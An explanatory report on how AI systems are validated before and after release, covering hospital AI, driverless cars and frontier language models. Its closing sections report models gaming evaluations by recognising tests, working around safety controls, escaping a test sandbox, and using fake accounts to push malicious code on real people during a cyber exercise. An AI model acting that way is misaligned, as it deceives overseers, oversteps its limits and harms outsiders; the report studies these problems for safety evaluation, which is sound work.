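Regulators may have seen unpublished studies that hospitals and patients usually can't see. The review covers one specialty and several regulators, so it doesn't show how typical this range is of FDA-cleared devices.

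Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the law should neither treat these systems as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

### Testing in each hospital

The results for Epic's new model show why a hospital should test a system on its own patients before relying on it. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases it caught with a threshold of 14. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that health systems often introduce such tools without validating them locally.

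Mass General Brigham's silent trial is a good example of how to test a model before clinicians use it. The team matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' own records, trained it on about 250,000 earlier visits and then stored its live predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. The best balance between missed cases and false alarms came at a threshold of 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a National Health Service team in Britain ran a similar silent trial of chest X-ray software and used the results to prepare a safety case.

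Small hospitals may not have enough patients for local validation. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If a model caught 60% of those, its true sensitivity could be from about 50% to 70%. Many small hospitals also lack the staff to do the analysis. Local validation also has to continue after the system goes live, but *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire their models.

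One proposal is a network of shared assurance laboratories that would test products for many hospitals at once. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group of health systems and technology companies, has promoted the idea, and the EU-funded TEF-Health network offers developers shared testing facilities in Europe. A laboratory with records from many hospitals could measure rare errors and performance in small groups of patients, and developers would not have to repeat the same tests for every customer.

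Critics worry about who would run the laboratories. Large academic hospitals have the data and the expertise, but some of them also develop AI or work closely with companies that sell it. Those hospitals could be judging their competitors or partners. The fees could also favour large companies over small ones. Publishing the test methods and excluding laboratories with a financial interest in a product would reduce these problems.

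A laboratory's results would also not replace local tests. Epic's model would have needed different thresholds at each of the four sites even if a laboratory had approved it. The study by Wong, Currey and colleagues suggests a practical compromise. All four health systems ran the same analysis, with the same definitions, on their own records and shared results but no patient data. A laboratory could supply the methods and statisticians for such studies, which would help small hospitals most.

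### Releasing a system in stages

A developer can also limit the harm from undiscovered errors by reducing human review gradually. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
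| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Review the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a sample each week |

The AI in Utah's pilot of initial prescriptions can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the damage from a mistake. This is one of three new AI pilots in the state, and the others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

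The number of prescriptions reviewed is small for a safety claim. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, by the same calculation as for the stop-sign detector. After 500 without an error, the limit is 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. These limits assume that the physicians notice every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to accept it. In a silent trial, the physician would choose a treatment without seeing the AI's choice, and researchers would compare the two.

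From the 101st patient, review can no longer stop a wrong prescription from reaching someone. The decision to move to that stage should therefore depend on how many prescriptions the physicians changed or rejected, and why, as well as on how many patients the AI has treated. Even if the physicians agreed with every prescription, that would show only that the AI prescribes as physicians do. The researchers would have to follow the patients to find out whether their skin improves and how many have side effects.

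## What evidence supports putting a driverless car on public roads?

A company can introduce driverless taxis in stages, much as Utah did with its prescribing AI. But road deaths are so rare per mile that even a large trial may have none, whether or not the car is safer than a human driver. Most of the evidence therefore comes from less serious crashes, simulations and tests on closed tracks.

### How many miles it takes

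In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the cars cause no deaths, the calculation is the same as for a stop-sign detector that passes every test, with miles in place of tests:

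*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

Driving about 275 million miles without a death would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

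Showing that the cars are better than human drivers usually takes much longer. Cars that are 20% safer have only a 9% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so testers have to count deaths and compare the total with the number expected at the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, they would expect about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the safer rate. Chance alone can produce a gap that large, and the test would detect the improvement only half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of detecting it would require 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5% improvement would require 215 billion.

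Larger improvements are easier to detect. If the cars prevented 80% of deaths, about 580 million miles would give the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testers can also count injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. Showing a 20% reduction in reported injuries takes 161 million miles.

The human death rate has also varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the number of miles required without a death falls to 214 million. However, this average includes motorcycles and old cars. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that the newer cars used as robotaxis are much safer than the average 12-year-old vehicle. Comparing robotaxis with human-driven cars of the same age would require more miles.

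### What the driverless miles show so far

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its mileage, while its competitors release little or none. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from about 220 million three months earlier. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds 50 million miles a quarter. At that rate, the total would reach about 350 million by early December.

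Waymo's total mileage exceeds the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that calculation applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. This crash is part of Waymo's record because its comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of fatal crashes.

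The evidence on less serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the same areas. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo.

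| Who made the comparison | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for location and, for injuries, unreported crashes | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without those adjustments | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report, 81% fewer injury crashes |
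| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

Waymo's reported 95% reduction in serious crashes means about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected from its benchmark. The benchmark covers ordinary streets but not motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

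The choice of benchmark matters even more in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use an IIHS figure of 1.27, which covers a wider urban area and is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo still has 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in its own analysis and 76% fewer in the IIHS figures.

Teoh and colleagues dealt with unreported crashes differently. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving driverless cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The researchers read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars might have met this test. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64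 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

Empty cars could make the injury figures look better, because there is nobody inside to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. In the IIHS data, 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymos caused no injury, compared with 55% for occupied ones. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflates also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

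A different human benchmark can even reverse the result. A report from Hunter College and the group Open Plans, described in the newsletter Changing Lanes, compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall, but 1.5 times the drivers' rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. The newsletter disputes this and notes that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If the figure rests on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers are still a reasonable benchmark for a taxi, but there are too few serious crashes for a reliable comparison.

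In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026), Zipper argued that the question was open. The IIHS study, published six months later, is the best answer so far because Waymo did not write it, though it relies on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports from the companies. Its findings apply to Waymo's cars on the streets of four cities up to 2024, and don't cover snow, motorways or other companies' cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers other companies by comparing types of crash, which requires no mileage data but can't show how often their cars crash.

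### Evidence from before the miles exist

All of these comparisons came after the cars were on the road. Before release, developers test their software on catalogues of dangerous situations, often reconstructed from real crashes. Waymo simulated its software in fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a catalogue of human crashes leaves out mistakes that only a machine would make.

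Unlike simulations, closed-track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors. They are too slow to replace simulation but good for checking it, as the Berkeley team found with its dummy pedestrian.

Gradual expansion then limits how many people face an undiscovered fault. Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. It started small again in San Francisco, with 70,000 miles in 2022, and reached 13.5 million in 2024. Early stages can expose common problems, but 74,000 miles without an injury would support only the claim that the injury rate is below about 40 per million miles, and the rate for human drivers is far lower than that.

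### Michigan's accelerated tests

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan presented a way to make dangerous moments common in testing and still estimate how often crashes would happen in normal traffic. The car under test drives among simulated vehicles that normally move like the human drivers in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of these vehicles may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in, and a neural network sets the probability of that move.

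Such a network is hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning. A crash follows hundreds of choices, most of which had nothing to do with it, so the useful information gets lost. Dense reinforcement learning keeps only the critical moments, when a crash could happen soon. The researchers find these moments by calculating an upper estimate of the chance of a crash within a short period, such as the next second.

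Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance for 20 seconds. A vehicle in the next lane then gets close enough to cut in dangerously, and three seconds later a second vehicle does the same. Training skips the safe periods and treats the two critical moments as consecutive. In an experiment on a simulated three-lane motorway, skipping safe periods removed 99.3% of the time steps and 80.5% of the runs. The network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

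To estimate the real crash rate, the researchers use importance sampling, which gives each crash a weight to correct for how much more often the test produces it. The weight of a run is

*W* = ∏ₖ *P(uₖ | sₖ)* / *q(uₖ | sₖ)*

Here *sₖ* is the traffic situation at step *k* and *uₖ* is what the surrounding vehicles do. *P* is the probability of that behaviour among human drivers, and *q* is its probability in the test. If a human driver would cut in once in 10,000 such situations and the simulated vehicle does so once in 10, the ratio is 0.001, so a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the vehicle could have cut in at an earlier step but didn't, that step has a ratio of 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, and the final weight becomes 0.0011.

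At all other steps the vehicles follow the human probabilities, so the ratio is 1. This solves a common problem with importance sampling over long runs, where multiplying hundreds of different ratios can make the weights vary wildly.

The researchers rewarded the network for reducing the uncertainty of the final crash-rate estimate, not for causing as many crashes as possible. They also trained it on data from a fixed test policy. When they trained it on data from its own changing behaviour instead, it caused more and more crashes, but the estimate was too low.

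| Test | Runs needed in normal traffic | Runs needed with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
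| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

These are the numbers of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. On the two-lane motorway, the trained traffic produced a crash in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. The researchers checked the method on this road against 234 million runs in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rate, crash types and impact speeds from the trained traffic closely matched those from the normal runs.

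The track results are harder to check, because nobody could drive 21 million normal runs on a track. The car was a Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, and it drove among virtual vehicles on a real road. Autoware is also much less safe than a commercial robotaxi should be. *TeraSim* (2025), a later simulation study, found about one crash every 240 miles with a newer version of Autoware, more than 2,000 times the human rate, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of everything around it.

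Feng and colleagues modelled other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not the weather, so their method mainly tests driving decisions. A car could do well on the test and still fail to see a cyclist in low sun. The estimated crash rate also depends on how closely the simulated drivers match real drivers in the city where the car will operate.

### The Mcity test

Mcity is a public-private research partnership at the University of Michigan with its own test track. Its Safety Assessment Program is an attempt to turn this research into a test that any developer could take. Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) describes the program's two parts. The "Driver's License Test" checks basic competence in ordinary situations. The "Driving Intelligence Test" puts the car through the kinds of dangerous situations that most often lead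 to crashes.

May Mobility, which makes driverless shuttles, says the first part of the Mcity test generates its scenarios at random. This makes it harder for a developer to prepare for particular scenarios. The company entered a shuttle identical to those it planned to run in Detroit, and testing began in November 2023. The American Center for Mobility, another Michigan test site, tested the shuttle on its own track as part of the same project. Michigan researchers have also put Autoware through both parts of the Mcity test.

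Mcity staff argued in The Hill that the car industry and NHTSA should support driving tests for driverless cars, as states do for new human drivers. A shared test would let the public compare companies, which they can't do using separate company reports. But a human licence test works partly because examiners can assume that a person who stops for one child will stop for another. A learned system may not generalise in the same way, so it needs to be tested in a much wider range of situations. Passing the Mcity test also has no legal effect, and a company that expects to fail can choose not to take it.

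### UL 4600 and its warning signs

Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting of UL 4600, the American safety standard for driverless vehicles, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. The developer must write a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its sensors, maintenance and interaction with people, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard does not set a minimum mileage or a driving test. It includes long lists of hazards that the developer must consider, to reduce the risk that a team overlooks one.

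UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a limit, each linked to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the case claims that the car comes within a metre of the cyclist in no more than one of every 10,000 passes. If the fleet does this in five of every 10,000, the claim is probably false, even if no cyclist has been hurt. The developer then has to find the cause and correct either the car or the argument.

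Ordinary performance measures, such as the average distance between crashes, can improve even when a claim in the safety case is false. Indicators can also reveal a problem long before there are enough crashes to count. But they cover only what the team has chosen to measure, and a limit that is too loose will hide the problem.

Waymo similarly says that it judges whether the car is "safe enough" through its safety case before releasing a new version, and that its crash comparisons do not establish that it is safe enough.

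### Who gives permission

Under US federal law, carmakers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA does not approve a model before sale, though it can investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards cover features such as brakes and airbags, but not how well a computer drives. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and another state agency licenses paid rides.

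Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will decide which types of vehicle to authorise and will license the operators of those without a driver. The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than the human average used in Waymo's comparisons, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow smaller pilot services under separate permits before then.

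UN vehicle regulations take a third approach, in which a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other participating countries accept that approval. An existing regulation covers automated lane keeping. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed the text of a much broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the main forum for adoption.

| Rules | Safety case before release | Independent test before release |
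|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Not required | Not required |
| California | Part of rules proposed in 2025 | Not required |
| Britain's full system | Depends on detailed regulations | Depends on detailed regulations |
| UN text of January 2026 | Required | Required where countries use type approval |

The American approach relies mostly on evidence gathered after release, so it needs good data. But companies don't have to report mileage nationally, and crash rates can't be calculated without it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to collect mileage every month for each location. They also consider their own method unsustainable, because people can't keep reading every crash report as fleets grow.

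### What Cruise's validation missed

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. After stopping, it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and did not recognise that someone was under the car. It therefore pulled over, which is usually sensible after a crash because a stopped car can cause another crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a crash. It estimated that a similar event with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

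Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by then. Its chance of driving that far without such an event was about 60% at the higher of those two rates and 95% at the lower. More road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault in time.

Testing what the car does after a collision could have revealed this fault much sooner. Many methods for testing driverless cars stop at the moment of impact because they are designed to count crashes. The Michigan tests, for example, end a run when the car crashes. To find the fault, engineers would have had to start from a scenario with a person already under the car and ask whether pulling over was still safe. A safety performance indicator would not have helped unless someone had already thought to make a claim about that situation.

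California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues later counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have been serious enough to report to the police, but they lacked suitable mileage data to compare Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers.

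## How are general-purpose AI models tested before release, and who checks the results?

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't list their models' operating conditions in advance the way a robotaxi company can. They also haven't agreed on a list of hazards. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to help build more capable AI, according to its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic also treats misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, as a separate catastrophic risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues would add theft of the model and social effects such as addiction.

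Time for testing is also short. OpenAI published the system cards (the reports on tests and safeguards that developers publish with their models) for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days apart.

### From a threshold to a release

Large developers organise the release decision around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reached the "High" level for biology if it could help someone with basic training create a known threat. It reached "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

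OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives the ratings.

| Step | What the developer does | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Defines dangerous levels of ability | High and Critical levels in three areas |
| Tests | Measures the model's abilities | Company tests, plus outside testing from 26 October |
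| Judgement | Decides which levels the model has reached | Critical for cyberattacks, High for biology and chemistry, High for self-improvement |
| Safeguards | Adds protections and checks that they work | Trained refusals, and separate programs that block dangerous biology requests |
| Publication | Releases the model and its system card | 17 November |

OpenAI can release a model despite rating it Critical, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. This was the first OpenAI model rated Critical for cybersecurity, after it found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Much of the claim that such a model is safe therefore depends on its safeguards, which need their own tests.

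### What outside biology tests changed

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. Testing that version shows what the model could do if someone got past the safeguards.

SecureBio developed one of the tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and researchers at MIT's Media Lab and Brazil's Federal University of ABC. It has 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. GPT-6.2 Astra answered about 61% correctly, compared with 21.6% for human experts and about 58% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer.

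The virology test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. OpenAI's o3 model had already scored twice as high as the experts in 2025, so a gain of another three points is little evidence of whether a model has moved from High to Critical. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological ability, and the model did worse than its predecessor on two other knowledge tests. The virology score supports the High rating, but there is no sign that it changed the release decision.

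A different test did lead to a change. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio checks whether a model will help someone evade that screening. In tests before release with the separate blocking programs switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request for such help, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions of the model on 6 November. The new version refused every request in the test, even with the blocking programs off.

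Every version with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected. The repair still matters because attackers can sometimes trick a blocking program, and developers switch it off for some trusted customers. OpenAI knew which test had exposed the weakness, so testing with new requests would better show whether the repair works more broadly.

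Other university tests have less influence on these decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test of social bias first developed at New York University and versions of a coding test first developed at Princeton, but both appear outside the chapter on catastrophic risks. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

### How much is judgement

Anthropic releases the same model as Claude Fable for general use and as Claude Mythos, with looser safeguards, for approved organisations. Its lower biological threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that version 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and acknowledged some uncertainty.

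It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2, released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific tasks with the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

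Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. But he says such decisions come down to "vibes", and wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold. This criticism is fair, because without a rule written beforehand, the company can give more weight to either the 15 days saved, which sounds alarming, or the score of 3 out of 10, which sounds reassuring.

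A test of online influence campaigns shows the same difficulty. A version of Mythos 5.1 without trained refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but they applied before the test began. A developer could decide in advance that a score in this range on an outdated test counts as a warning until a better test replaces it.

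### How a benchmark is built, and how it fails

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its builders define the ability they want to measure, write tasks that represent it, ask experts to check the answers, and usually have people attempt the tasks for comparison. For the virology test, dozens of virologists contributed questions. Other virologists then answered the questions closest to their own specialties, with internet access.

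Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its builders say it measures. The virology test measures knowledge of laboratory problems. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and manual skill, so a high score is a reason for concern but doesn't measure the danger. An experiment in which novices do harmless laboratory work with and without the model would come closer to measuring it, but would be slow and expensive.

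Models can also use shortcuts, such as guessing the answer from a question's wording. SecureBio wrote a second version of the virology test that makes this harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts do not explain much of its score.

If a model's training data include the test questions, a good score may also show only that the model remembers the answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Models can't have memorised unpublished results, but such results are hard to collect, and small tests give imprecise scores.

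The usual 95% interval for a score *p* on *n* questions is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 84% to 96%, so a model that gets 94 right may be no better. If a model predicted 15 of 21 experiments correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 86%. Halving the width of such an interval takes four times as many questions.

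A score of 61% on the 322 virology questions has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is larger than the 3-point gain over GPT-6 Astra. Because both models answered the same questions, comparing their results question by question could detect a smaller difference than the two separate margins suggest. SecureBio ran the test ten times, which reduces the effect of random variation in the answers but doesn't show how the model would do on different questions.

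The fourth weakness is saturation. When most models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, or far above the people used for comparison, the benchmark stops distinguishing between models. Developers then need a harder one, and results from the old and new tests are difficult to compare.

Even a good benchmark can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. If the true rate were 0.01%, a test with 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of finding no cases. Across ten million outputs, the same rate would produce about 1,000 cases.

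### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, examined how common these problems are. For the study, 29 experts read papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and answered a standard set of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its builders chose the tasks and how they scored the answers.

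About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure something without a clear or agreed definition, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Two teams can therefore both claim to test harmlessness and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers often couldn't tell whether one model was better or had scored higher by chance.

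About 27% relied on tasks that were easy to obtain, such as questions from existing exams. For example, an exam written for people without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that passes it may still fail at arithmetic with larger numbers. The team made eight recommendations, including first defining the ability being tested and reporting uncertainty.

The review judged what researchers wrote about their benchmarks. It did not measure how wrong the scores were or cover companies' private tests. Still, its findings are a good reason to ask for a definition and a margin of error before relying on any score in a system card.

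### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks but only 0.1% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.28%, less than a third of the real one. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measurement more precise but would not correct this error.

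In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real example 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task. The models are now old, and the researchers asked them directly, so the results don't show how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

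Developers check the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it has recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", and Anthropic counts cases in which Claude mentions a grader. These counts can miss recognition that the model doesn't write down. This is a growing problem, because Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

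In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

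Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training has improved the models or they have become better at noticing when they are being tested. Test results would be the same in both cases, but behaviour after release would be very different, so better scores on that test can't show which explanation is correct.

More realistic tests could make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated deployment using records of its staff's work with its coding agent, which should be harder to tell from real use. Researchers can also look inside a model for signals linked to recognising a test, suppress them and see whether behaviour gets worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour increased in some tests. This method is promising because it doesn't rely on what the model writes,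 but it can only suppress signals that researchers have found.

### What access outside testers receive

Outside testers can find problems the developer missed. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, for example, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. How much testers can learn depends on the access the developer agrees to give them.

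| Tester | Access | Control over methods or publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, on GPT-6.2 Astra | Several versions of the model, 18 days from first access to final report | OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance, and SecureBio chose the methods |
| UK AISI, on Claude Mythos 5 | The model with its cyber safeguards off | AISI published its own incident report |
| METR, October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review |
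| METR, November assessment of Anthropic | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact private information |

Britain's AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra for misalignment and checked how easily people could monitor its reasoning. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, tested the model's alignment. Neither AISI nor the American government's testing framework can force a company to take part.

Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a university team that tries without an agreement may lose its account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues from MIT, Princeton and other institutions asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Later that year, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for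 research on AI trustworthiness that involves bypassing digital locks.

Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to provide such protection, but only to testers who follow accepted practice, and only if injured people can still claim compensation. The AISI incident supports those conditions because a test by a competent government team affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part, and complete immunity would have left them without a remedy.

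### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. In October 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misalignment.

The risk report is structured much like a safety case. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It describes each of these as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments can support "very unlikely" if their errors are independent. But if models can recognise tests, both the record of earlier models and the tests of the current ones may be too favourable.

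In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that are not in the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

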